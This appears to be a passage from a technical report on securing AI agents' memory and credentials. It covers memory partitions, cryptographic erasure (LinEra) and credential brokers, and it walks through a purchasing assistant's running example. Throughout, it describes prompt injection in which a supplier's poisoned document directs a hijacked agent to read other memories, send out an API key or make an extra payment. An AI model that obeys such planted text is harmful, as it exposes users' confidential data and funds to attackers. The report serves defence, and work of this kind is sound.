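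Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, counting forbidden facts in the assembled context before any model answered. With the rule, the context contained all 79 allowed facts and none of the 79 forbidden ones. Without it, the context also contained all 79 forbidden facts, as the scenarios were designed to ensure. The system used the public-only fallback in all 16 scenarios that called for it. Liu acknowledges that the zero follows from the rule's construction, since the rule compares two sets and doesn't depend on how a model behaves. The test is useful mainly as evidence that the program applies the rule correctly, and it gives little evidence of how often the rule would interfere with real work.

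Liu also audited three kinds of store. The buffer of recent messages serves only the current turn, and the search over long-term summaries fetches only items with a permitted audience. The knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people and things, fetches items first and then drops those that fail the check. That order is safe only if nothing computed before the drop can affect what the reader sees. The flaw in *Entity-Collision* was that something computed before the drop could. A direct lookup in the graph returns the same "not found" response for a forbidden item as for a missing one, so a reader can't learn that a secret record exists.

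The rule depends on the channel identifying the participants correctly, and it errs on the side of withholding too much. For example, if the buyer tells supplier A and supplier B the same fact in separate conversations, the agent can't mention it when both are present.

### One supplier out of twelve

The "Buyer alone" row in the table is the important one for a hijacked agent. The purchasing assistant may well have read the poisoned document on day 60 with no supplier in the conversation. The buyer would then be the only viewer, so every memory would pass the check, and the planted text could direct the agent to any of them. Liu does not claim to prevent this, since the rule governs what enters the prompt and not what the agent does next.

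An operator could close some of this gap by treating whoever wrote any untrusted text in the session as a viewer. A session that opens supplier A's document could then read only public information and memories whose audience includes supplier A, even if the buyer is the only person using it. This extends Liu's rule in a way Liu did not test, and it requires the system to know who wrote each document.

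At the end of day 60, a hijacked session with no boundary between suppliers can read all 2,400 turns of the assistant's history. A session confined to one of the 12 suppliers can read 2,400 ÷ 12 = 200 turns, or about 8%. This assumes that no notes from one supplier's partition have ended up in another's, and that every route into memory enforces the boundary.

Some jobs need more than one partition. To compare quotes from three suppliers, the assistant needs 600 turns of history within reach, and for a yearly budget it may need all 2,400. If one session in ten needs everything and a hijack is equally likely in any session, the average number of turns within reach is

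0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 2,400 = 420

and the occasional wide sessions account for 240 of these. An attacker whose text is already in memory can do better than the average. The text sits in supplier A's partition until the yearly budget comes round, and the session that loads all twelve partitions may load the planted text with them. The worst case is still 2,400 turns, unless the operator keeps untrusted text out of wide sessions or prevents those sessions from sending anything out.

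A job that draws on many sources often doesn't need a single session that can read them all. To compare prices from twelve suppliers, the operator can run a separate session for each supplier, have each return one number, and give only those numbers to a final session. Supplier A could still cause its own session to report a false price, but it couldn't pass an instruction through a field that accepts only a price. This works less well for questions such as which supplier has been most helpful in a crisis, where the useful answer is a paragraph.

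Strict partitions could make agents' work substantially less complete. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems in which agents act for several users, with and without a memory that combined private and shared parts. Memory raised the completeness of the agents' work by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. It also raised the rate at which information reached places where the wrong people could see it, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. Even the lowest rate with memory exceeded the highest without it, so the privacy instructions didn't cancel out the effect of sharing.

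A milder option is to sort memories by subject within the prompt. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorting memories into fixed partitions reduced leakage between subjects in six of seven models. But the model still received every memory, so this may prevent accidental leaks, but a hijacker could still read everything.

### Summaries that cross the partitions

A summary can reveal partitioned information even when no one reads across the partition. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of an agent that serves a research group and records useful methods in a shared playbook. The agent records one member's crystallography settings there. When a colleague who is allowed to read the playbook asks what the group is working on, the agent's answer reveals the first member's unpublished research direction.

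For this reason, Lin and colleagues require a separate check of all the entries that went into a summary before the system releases it. Under the audience rule, the natural choice is to restrict the summary to people in the audience of every source. If one source has the audience {buyer, A} and the other has {buyer, B}, only the buyer may read the summary. A summary of business with all twelve suppliers then could not be read in any session that admits a supplier or a supplier's document.

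That will sometimes be stricter than necessary, because a summary may contain nothing sensitive. A supplier learns little about any one competitor from an average price across twelve suppliers. But if the average covers two suppliers and comes to £11, the one that charges £10 can work out that the other charges £12. The check has to account for what a reader already knows, which is difficult to automate.

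It also needs a list of the sources. Liu's knowledge graph kept summaries of people and organisations that could combine facts from several audiences, but it didn't record where each fact came from. The system couldn't check these summaries, so it withheld them from everyone except the owner. A compaction summary has the same problem if it covers conversations with several suppliers and doesn't record which conversation each sentence came from.

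### Protecting memory from the machine's operator

All of these checks are software, and whoever controls the machine can bypass them. A cloud operator, or an intruder with the operator's privileges, can read the agent's working memory directly. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor stops even the operating system from reading. Before sending any data, a remote party can request attestation, cryptographic evidence that the expected program is running on genuine hardware.

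Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, survey how hardware-based isolation could protect agents. The data to protect includes conversation history, the searchable memory store and the key-value cache of intermediate results. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 extends protection to the graphics processor, where the cache is often held.

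Protecting one component of an agent doesn't automatically protect the others. Forough and colleagues sketch a single-agent design in which the model, local memory and credentials are inside the protected boundary, but external storage, search services and tools are outside it or only partly covered. Much of the evidence comes from systems that answer one request at a time, and only some of it transfers to agents with lasting memory. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that protects an agent end to end.

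Trusted hardware also does not stop a hijack. The processor lets the approved program read the memory, and an agent that follows a planted instruction is still running that program. Attestation confirms which code is running, but not whether a supplier's document has misled the model. The purchasing assistant would still need its partitions, because without them a hijacked session could read all 2,400 turns even inside a perfectly sealed machine.

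## Can erasing memory protect the past from a later theft?

Partitions limit what a hijacked session can read, but they don't stop a thief who copies the whole storage. An old record is safe from that thief only if no readable copy remains. Forward secrecy makes old encrypted messages unreadable by erasing their keys after use. It is harder to achieve for an agent's memory, which tends to hold several copies of anything important, most of them in the agent's own words.

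Suppose that on day 20 supplier A offers the purchasing assistant a confidential price of £9.40 a box. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and records the price as a separate fact. A week later it writes a profile of supplier A from the summary. The harness also computes an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and makes it searchable. The operator backs up everything each night. If supplier A withdraws the offer and asks the company to delete it, the buyer can delete the original message, but the price remains in the recorded fact, in the backups, and probably in the summary and the profile. It may also remain in the database file, because many databases mark a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it.

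### Copies that survive an ordinary deletion

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what survives in summaries by comparing pairs of agents. One agent received a secret code, stored a summary that contained it and then deleted the original message. The other went through the same steps without receiving the code. A single direct question recovered the code from 68% of the exposed agents in one set of 200 and 64% in another, and from none of the agents that never received it.

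The summaries in this test were just the old messages joined together, so they always contained the code. A second test instead stored the three parts of the code in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, although a search of the memory for the complete code would have found nothing. With one answer format, the official recovery rate for the model Mistral was zero because the scoring program checked the wrong field, but its replies contained the code in 77 of 104 cases.

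In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote the summaries. Deleting only the original text left planted codes recoverable from the summaries in about 20% of cases, roughly the same as deleting nothing. Rewriting the affected summaries, deleting them, or blacking out the code each reduced recovery to zero. The deletion tests covered only 50 conversation histories per setting, and random codes are easier to find and remove than facts a model can paraphrase.

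Commercial assistants can also reveal personal details after a user deletes them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five assistants invented personal details, deleted all memories and chat histories, and then asked about the details. They used uncommon details to make lucky guesses unlikely. After ordinary conversations, direct questions recovered 26.7% of the details from ChatGPT, 23.8% from Copilot, 13.4% from Replika, 0.6% from Claude and none from Gemini, though Gemini leaked some in other tests. Outsiders can't inspect these systems, so the researchers couldn't tell where the surviving copies were.

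Storage adds copies that the agent can't see. Vector databases, which hold embeddings, often link each one to its neighbours in a graph, and removing an entry could break the paths that searches follow. Many therefore use soft deletion, which hides the entry from results but leaves it in the file. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 entries in each of three such databases. They recovered all 500 from the files of both ChromaDB and FAISS. Their tools couldn't read the file format of the third, Weaviate, but its files grew after the deletion.

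A model can partly reconstruct the original text from an embedding. On synthetic clinical records, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered the patient's surname in 49.9% of cases. On real intensive-care notes they recovered almost nothing at first, because their reconstruction model had been trained on Wikipedia-style text. Further training on medical text improved the results considerably, so text that can't be recovered from an embedding today may be recoverable later.

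Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found a more basic problem in mem0, an open-source memory system for agents. Its delete function copies the old text into a history table. After they deleted every memory that mem0's search returned for three secrets, no live memory mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in mem0's files.

### Cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure lets an operator erase a record without finding and overwriting every copy, some of which are in backups that the operator can't change. The operator encrypts each record before storing it and destroys the key when the record must be erased. The encrypted copies can then stay in free pages, index files and backups, since nobody can read them.

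Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a scheme in which the database encrypts a user's deleted embeddings and then discards the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and their reconstruction model recovered nothing afterwards. But because the embeddings are encrypted only at deletion, a backup from the day before still contains usable copies. They acknowledge this limit, comparing it to someone recording a conversation before a key change. They also found that deleting a key from an ordinary database can leave it in the database's free pages, so they recommend storing keys in separate hardware.

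Storing a separate random key for every record would mean protecting thousands of secrets. The one-way chain used for messages needs only one secret, but each key reveals all the later ones, so the agent can't make one record unreadable while keeping an earlier one readable.

A puncturable key solves this problem. A pseudorandom function F takes a secret S and a tag t and returns a value that looks random to anyone without S. In *Constrained Pseudorandom Functions and Their Applications*, Boneh and Waters describe keys that can compute such a function only on certain inputs. Puncturing is a special case in which the owner replaces S with a key that works for every tag except one.

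Ameur and colleagues use a well-known tree construction. A small version has a random seed at the root and eight leaves, labelled 000 to 111. Hashing a seed with a 0 in front gives the seed of its left child, and hashing it with a 1 in front gives the seed of its right child. Each leaf's value is the key for one record, so the root is enough to compute all eight keys.

To forget record 010, the store computes and keeps the seeds of nodes 1, 00 and 011, then erases the root. Seven keys remain usable: node 1 leads to the four leaves that start with 1, node 00 leads to 000 and 001, and node 011 is itself a leaf. The missing key could be derived only from the root, node 0 or node 01. The store no longer has any of these, and recovering them from the remaining seeds would require reversing the hash.

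The real tree has 32 levels, and each deletion adds at most 32 seeds of 40 bytes to the secret state. In one test, the state grew to about 95 kilobytes after 100 deletions. The store can shrink the state back to a single seed by re-encrypting the surviving records, which took about a minute for a million records.

An earlier system called Holepunch (IACR, 2023) uses puncturable keys to delete files. Once the owner has deleted a file, a thief who steals the current key can't regenerate that file's key. This works for independent files, but an agent's summary of a message has its own key, which survives when the owner deletes the message.

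### Making a memory's key depend on its sources

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues propose, closes this gap by computing a memory's key from the keys of its parents, meaning the items it was written from. A source, such as a message or a tool result, has no parents. If t_o is the random tag of item o, the key of a source is

k_o = F(S, t_o)

and the key of a derived memory with parents p_1 to p_m is

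k_o = HKDF(k_p1 ‖ … ‖ k_pm ‖ F(S, t_o); I_o)

Here ‖ joins values end to end, HKDF is a standard one-way key derivation function, and I_o is a label that contains the item's tag.

In the example, the summary's key depends on the key of supplier A's message, and the profile's key depends on the summary's key. Once the store punctures S at the message's tag, it can no longer compute the message's key, so it can't compute the summary's or the profile's either. One puncture makes every descendant unreadable, including copies in backups that the operator has forgotten. The store still looks up the descendants to remove their keys from working memory and tidy the files, but the stored copies are protected whether or not it finds them.

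Each derived memory also has its own term, F(S, t_o), so the buyer can forget a mistaken fact without losing the message behind it. The list of parents is stored unencrypted, but if someone alters it, decryption fails. (The same kind of record can help a system decide how far to trust a memory, which is a separate use.)

LinEra protects embeddings in the same way. It encrypts them in groups, with 64 per group in the tests with agents, under a key that depends on every member's key. To forget one member, the store decrypts the group, punctures S and re-encrypts the remaining embeddings under a new key. This also makes old copies of the group unreadable.

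### The security game

Ameur and colleagues define the guarantee through a game between an attacker and the store. The store starts by flipping a coin in secret. The attacker can then make three kinds of request, in any order:

- Store a text of the attacker's choice, with parents of the attacker's choice.
- Store one of two texts of equal length, with the coin deciding which.
- Forget an item.

The attacker sees every encrypted text the store has ever written, including deleted and overwritten versions, and the full record of parents. Finally, the attacker receives the store's current secret S and guesses the coin. For the guess to count, the attacker must first have asked the store to forget every coin-dependent text or one of its ancestors. The attacker's advantage is

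|2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1|

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. The store is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage.

An attacker can win this game against a store with one key per record. The attacker stores a message, stores a coin-dependent summary as the message's child, asks the store to forget the message, and then reads the summary with the current key. Against LinEra, the attacker would have to guess a hidden 256-bit value or break the encryption. Even after 2^64 computations of each hash function and about a billion deletions, guessing would contribute less than 2^−155 to the attacker's advantage. The main proof treats the hash functions as perfectly random, and Ameur and colleagues give a second proof without that assumption.

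The attacker chooses all the texts and parents in the game, so the proof holds whatever the agent writes. But it covers only recorded descendants. If an agent copies a price from a message that the store didn't record as a parent, the copy stays readable.

### Deciding what counts as a parent

Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for recording a memory's parents. The *sound rule* includes every item in the model's context when it wrote the memory, whether or not the model appears to have used it. The *attributed rule* includes only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's.

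The sound rule works because a model can't copy from a message it has never seen, either directly or through other memories. If a memory isn't a descendant of supplier A's message, the model saw neither the message nor any of its descendants when writing that memory, or the store would have recorded it as a descendant. The same is true of every earlier memory the model saw at that point, so the price can't have come through those memories either. The store needs only a record of what was in each prompt, and no information about how the model works.

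The attributed rule has no such guarantee. A summary of a busy day may mention the £9.40 in half a sentence, and its embedding may be closer to those of three long messages about delivery dates than to that of supplier A's message. The store would then not record supplier A's message as a parent of the summary, and the summary would remain after that message was deleted.

### A test with planted secrets

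To see how often this matters, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten very long conversations between two people. Together, the conversations contain 5,953 turns in 272 sessions. In the first version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, wrote a summary and several facts for each session, with related earlier memories also in its context. In the second, it extracted facts from windows of four turns and saw no earlier memories.

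The store then had to forget the turns containing the secrets, and the attacker received all the files and the current keys. A secret counted as recovered if the attacker could find it in a readable record or the files' raw bytes, use an embedding to pick the true sentence from 100 similar ones, or read a descendant that mentioned the secret's topic.

| Method of forgetting | Secrets recovered, session summaries | Secrets recovered, four-turn windows |
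|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion (removing the entries) | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| One key per record, or one per period | 67 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| LinEra, attributed rule | 13 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| LinEra, sound rule | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

All 67 secrets in the second row leaked through text the model had written. The model had copied 60 of the 71 word for word into a derived memory. LinEra's zero under the sound rule mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the rule erases every memory in which the model could have put the secret.

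How much the other methods leak depends on the model. In an earlier run with a much smaller model, the method using separate keys leaked 22 of 35 secrets. None of the models tested was as capable as those in current commercial agents, which may copy secrets more or less often.

### The fan-in law

The sound rule also erases memories that have nothing to do with the secret. If the assistant had supplier A's price in its context when it noted another supplier's holiday dates, forgetting the price also makes the holiday note unreadable. In the smaller run, forgetting 35 turns erased 526 items under the sound rule, compared with 56 under the attributed rule.

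The size of this loss depends on fan-in, the number of original inputs behind a derived memory. Suppose a memory has fan-in f, and the operator forgets each input independently with probability p. The memory survives only if all f inputs survive, which has probability (1 − p)^f. The probability of losing it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^f

With p = 1% and f = 4, this is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%. With f = 100 it is 63%.

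A memory's fan-in is the number of inputs it derives from, including those that reach it through earlier summaries. LoCoMo has about 22 turns per session, but the session summaries and facts had an average fan-in of 181.5 because the model's input also included older memories, each derived from many inputs. Forgetting a random 1% of turns erased 73.0% of these summaries and facts. With four-turn windows, the average fan-in was 3.8, and forgetting 1% of turns erased 3.8% of the derived memories.

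The law predicts an expected loss of 77.2% for the session writer, based on the measured fan-in of each memory. Using only the average fan-in, 181.5, would give 84%. That is too high because fan-in varies widely and increasing an already large fan-in adds little loss. For example, if half the memories had a fan-in of 4 and the other half 359, the average would still be 181.5, but the expected loss would be only 51%.

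The purchasing assistant has accumulated 2,400 turns by the end of day 60, and how much it loses by forgetting some of them depends on how it organises its notes. If it writes each daily summary from that day's 40 turns alone, forgetting a random 1% of turns erases 33% of the summaries on average. If each summary also draws on the previous one, as repeated compaction does, forgetting a single turn from day 1 erases all 60 summaries, and forgetting a random turn would erase about half of them on average. Separate partitions for the twelve suppliers would confine the loss to one supplier's notes.

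The law applies to deletions scattered at random, but real requests may come in clusters. One percent of the assistant's history is 24 turns. If these all come from one day, forgetting them erases only one of the 60 independent daily summaries, or 1.7%, compared with 33% for random deletions. To estimate how many summaries will be erased, an operator therefore needs to know which turns people are likely to ask the assistant to forget, as well as how many.

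### The cost in answer quality, and rewriting what was lost

After the deletions, Ameur and colleagues had the same model answer questions from the surviving derived memories. They left out any question whose evidence they had deliberately deleted. They scored each answer with F1, which measures how closely its words match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Writer | Turns forgotten | Derived memories erased | F1 before | F1 after forgetting | F1 after rewriting |
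|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session summaries | 1% | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Session summaries | 10% | 99.6% | 27.8 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Four-turn windows | 1% | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| Four-turn windows | 10% | 32.7% | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

The last column gives the result of re-derivation, in which the model writes new memories for the affected sessions or windows from the surviving turns and memories. The new memories can't contain the forgotten secret unless another source repeats it. After the loss of 1% of turns, re-derivation meant rewriting 169 sessions and took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-turn windows, the model had to rewrite only 57 short windows. (Replaying an agent's work without a bad input is a related technique for repairing poisoned memory.)

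Four-turn windows produced better answers even before any deletion, so a low fan-in didn't reduce quality in this test. But the test covered only short answers to questions. An assistant that has to judge a supplier's conduct over a year may need summaries that draw on hundreds of turns, which will have a high fan-in.

Existing software may also have to change before the sound rule is practical. By default, mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so every memory written soon after a forgotten message has that message as a parent. With LinEra added, forgetting two of six messages left only 1 of 11 memories. In a longer run with 60 messages, 3 of 130 memories were left.

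### What a thief can still learn

In arguing for the sound rule, Ameur and colleagues assume that the sources are independent, but real messages often aren't. If supplier A's invoice shows 100 boxes for £940, forgetting the message with the offer doesn't hide the price. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemCut* with 456 secrets in long conversations. They deleted the messages that disclosed each secret and everything derived from them, then gave a model the surviving messages relevant to that secret. In 85% to 99% of cases the model could still work out the secret, though no single surviving message revealed it. Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations to contain enough evidence for this, so these figures don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

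In the simplest memory system tested, the assistant's own search recovered only 57% to 60% of the secrets after the deletion. A thief with the files isn't limited to that search, so asking the assistant is a poor way to check that the secrets are gone. When a model chose ten more messages from twenty search results and these were deleted too, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable, mainly because the search had missed some of the evidence.

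Lin and colleagues propose a stricter check called verified forgetting. The operator lists the stores and access routes that the deletion claim covers, chooses a set of probing queries, and sets a limit ε before testing. For each deleted item, the probability that a probe exposes it must be at most ε. The operator must also show that the item was accessible before the deletion, because otherwise a failed probe isn't evidence that the deletion worked.

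Deletion can't recall copies that left the system earlier, such as an email that quotes the price. A copy of the secret S from before the deletion is worse, because it can decrypt every record that existed at the time, including those in old backups. The operator must therefore keep S out of the nightly backup. But if only one copy of S exists, a hardware failure could make the entire memory unreadable, so the operator needs a spare copy and must puncture it at every deletion too.

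Some information about deleted items also remains visible. LinEra leaves each item's parents, size and creation time unencrypted. A thief could see that something on day 20 led to a dozen later memories, but not what it was. Search results can also reveal a deletion. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which removing a record measurably changed which other texts a search returned, and five queries were enough to detect the change with 61.1% accuracy.

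A thief gets the most from memory still in use, because the agent has to keep the keys to it. If the purchasing assistant has never deleted anything, a thief who takes its files and keys at the end of day 60 can read all 2,400 turns, with or without LinEra. If the operator erases turns after 14 days, the thief gets 14 × 40 = 560 turns in full, plus whatever the assistant's notes contain about the other 1,840.

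LinEra currently doesn't suit this kind of routine expiry, because forgetting an old turn would also erase the summary meant to replace it. If the turn and the summary had separate keys, the operator could destroy the turn and keep the summary. This would still protect the details that the summary omits.

An operator could combine the two approaches by encrypting each turn under both its LinEra key and a second key that isn't used to derive its descendants' keys. Destroying the second key would expire only that turn, while puncturing S would erase the turn and its descendants. Ameur and colleagues did not test this design. One drawback is that the model couldn't use expired turns to rewrite a summary destroyed by a later deletion.

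## How should an agent's credentials be held, limited and rotated?

Erasing the purchasing assistant's notes does not disable a stolen payment key, which works until it expires or someone cancels it. Much of the risk therefore depends on how many copies of the key exist and where they are.

### Where a pasted key ends up

Suppose that on day 10 the buyer pastes the payment company's API key into the chat so that the assistant can look up an overdue invoice. (An API key is a string that identifies a customer's software to a service, and is usually a bearer token.) *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes what can follow as a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence.

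The paste introduces the key into the context, and propagation starts immediately because the harness saves the conversation. If the lookup fails, the error message may quote the whole request, and the harness may write that message to a log. The assistant may also save the key in its memory file for next time. If it writes a script to check invoices every morning, it may put the key there too. After the nightly backup there could be five copies, most of them in systems designed to keep text and make it easy to find.

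The trigger may come weeks later, when a supplier's document contains a hidden request for the key or the model mistakenly includes the key in an email. In the execution stage, someone uses the key for whatever the payment company allows, which may include making payments as well as reading invoices. In the persistence stage, the key keeps working from the thief's own computer, outside the agent and the company's controls.

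Developers often expose credentials themselves. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), the instructions for many agent frameworks have developers store API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings a program can read while it runs. Kenney and colleagues also cite the security company GitGuardian's count of about 23.8 million secrets in public code uploaded to GitHub in 2024, though the count doesn't show how many still worked. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for the secrets of applications with access to company accounts, then used the compromised applications inside those companies.

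An operator can prevent introduction and propagation entirely by keeping reusable credentials out of the context and out of anything the agent's code can read. This doesn't prevent execution, as Kenney and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that has never seen a key can still request a harmful payment that the key permits.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker holds the key and makes the authenticated request for the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one for a healthcare company, which runs as a separate program beside each agent. An audit of the company's agents had found credentials in start-up scripts, in files that any user of the machine could read, and in the agents' own working folders. With a broker of this kind, the purchasing assistant would look up an invoice as follows:

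1. The operator stores the payment key in the broker and records which server the key is for.
2. The assistant receives only the name of the connection, such as "payments".
3. To look up an invoice, the assistant sends the broker a request without a key.
4. The broker checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the assistant has made recently.
5. If the request passes, the broker adds the key and forwards it to the payment company.
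6. The broker returns the payment company's answer to the assistant.

An attacker who takes over the assistant can send requests to the broker but can't copy the key. Someone who reads the assistant's context or steals its memory files won't find it there either.

The broker can also restrict which actions the agent may request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent a narrow permission that it can't pass on, instead of general use of a key. For example, the broker might accept a request to read one specified invoice and refuse any other request to the payment company's interface.

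Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested the company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran code in the product's isolated environment and made 16 checks, each with an expected result set in advance. All 16 gave the expected result.

One probe sent a request to GitHub from code that contained no key. GitHub accepted the request, which showed that the broker had authenticated it. This probe mattered because an environment with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. Other probes searched for the key in environment variables and in 12 places where software commonly stores credentials. Probes also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and the replies didn't contain the key. OpenAI's server rejected a request for lack of credentials while the GitHub connection was active, so the broker wasn't adding its GitHub key to requests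 for other services.

A second connection, to an economic data service, didn't work because the broker put the key in a header and the service needed it in the web address. No key leaked, but the failure shows that an operator still has to configure each connection correctly.

Sixteen probes are enough to catch an obvious fault but can't show how the product would hold up against a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not test what happens if the approved server redirects a request elsewhere, or if an attacker takes over that server. They also rated eight threats before and after the use of a broker, multiplying a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood by another for impact. These ratings are their own judgements:

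| Threat | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |

Excessive access remains the highest-rated threat because a broker doesn't change what a key permits at the payment company. Prompt injection also remains a serious threat because it influences what the agent asks for.

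The broker's list of approved destinations needs as much protection as the keys, because anyone who can change it may be able to have the keys sent to them. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) reports a similar flaw, which Docker has fixed, where a malicious update to an agent kit the user had already approved could send API keys to an attacker's server. Storing many customers' keys in one place also makes that place a more valuable target. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), a single break-in may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of the service's users.

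### Narrow scopes and token exchange

The scope of a credential is the set of actions the service allows its holder to take. When the purchasing assistant only needs to look up invoices, the operator can give it a credential that can read invoices but can't make payments. For sessions that make payments, the operator can ask the payment company to limit the amount and the recipients. These limits hold even if the broker fails, because the payment company enforces them.

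Limiting who a credential can pay may not be enough. In the running example, the poisoned document came from a supplier, who may only want an extra payment to their own account. A credential that can pay only supplier A would allow that, so the operator also needs a limit on the amount or a check against a real order.

Token exchange makes it practical to issue a separate credential for each task. The assistant presents two tokens to an authorisation server, one identifying the buyer it is working for and one identifying the assistant. The server checks the company's rules and issues a new token, which can name both of them and permit only the current task. The payment company can then tell that the assistant made a request on the buyer's behalf. If the two shared a key, the payment company's records would not show which of them had made the request.

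*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a system that uses token exchange in this way and lets an agent pass a task to another agent only if its own permissions allow it. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar design in which a token lasts five minutes by default. An agent with a longer task can renew its token a limited number of times, for the same or a narrower scope.

An agent's powers can also grow while its credentials stay the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. It recommends a new approval whenever an operator adds a tool or a tool's description changes.

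### Tokens bound to a key

Even a narrowly scoped bearer token is useful to a thief. Binding a token to its sender makes it work only with a private key that the rightful holder keeps. There are two common ways to do this.

With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard from 2023, the agent's software generates a public and a private key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the software uses the private key to sign a statement that includes the time, the web address and the type of request. The receiving service checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a new statement without the private key, so the service rejects the token.

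Mutual TLS applies the same idea to the encrypted connection. Normally only the server proves its identity when a connection opens. In mutual TLS the client does so too, with a certificate and a private key, and the service checks that the token belongs to that certificate. An operator who uses mutual TLS still needs scopes, because it doesn't specify what an agent may do or how far it may pass on its authority (*InterSAGE*, 2026).

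Binding a token helps much less against an attacker who controls the agent. When the hijacked agent makes a request, its software signs the request with the correct key, so it passes the service's check. If the key is in an ordinary file, the attacker may also be able to copy it and use it elsewhere. *Agent Authenticator* therefore creates the key in secure hardware that never releases it.

| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Token bound to a key in secure hardware |
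|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Works until it expires or someone revokes it | Useless |
| Control of the agent | Works through the agent, and the attacker may copy it | Works through the agent while the attacker keeps control |

The bottom right cell is the weak compromise from Garratt's thesis. Here too, an attacker who can make the hardware sign arbitrary statements may have it sign some with future times and use them after losing access. The service can prevent this in the same way, by requiring each statement to include a fresh random number that it has just sent.

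### How long a stolen copy works

Suppose a thief copies one of the purchasing assistant's credentials at the end of day 60. If the credential is a static key due for replacement at the end of day 90, the copy works for 90 − 60 = 30 days if nobody notices the theft. If the operator discovers the theft at the end of day 74 and revokes the key immediately, the copy works for 74 − 60 = 14 days. A copied bearer token that expires after an hour works for at most an hour, whether or not anyone discovers the theft.

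| What the thief copied | Works for, if revoked on discovery | Works for, if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Static key, due for replacement on day 90 | 14 days | 30 days |
| Static key, replaced every seven days | 3 days | 3 days |
| One-hour bearer token | At most 1 hour | At most 1 hour |
| One-hour token and the refresh token behind it | About 14 days | Until the refresh token expires |
| One-hour token bound to a key the thief lacks | No time | No time |

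The second row assumes that the operator replaces the key at the end of day 63. Rotation reliably ends the thief's access here because the thief has only a copy of the old key and no way to get the next one. If the attacker still controls the agent, they may be able to use the new key too.

Refresh tokens are the main exception to the one-hour limit. Many services issue a short-lived access token along with a longer-lived refresh token, which the software exchanges for a new access token every hour. A thief who copies the refresh token can do the same. Some services reduce this risk by issuing a new refresh token at each use and treating reuse of an old one as a sign of theft. If the thief uses the stolen token first, the assistant's next renewal fails, and the service can cancel all the tokens in that series.

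A thief can still do great harm with a credential that expires after an hour. If they know what they want, they may need only minutes to download a large set of records, as the theft of Salesloft's tokens showed.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of Drift's customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. To make this work, Drift's owner, Salesloft, held an access token for each of these customers' Salesforce accounts.

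According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's servers at Amazon and took the customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept the secrets for deploying its software in GitHub, so a break-in there put the Amazon servers at risk too. Customers who turned on Drift depended on the security of both, which most had probably never considered.

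From at least 8 to 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export data from many companies, according to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

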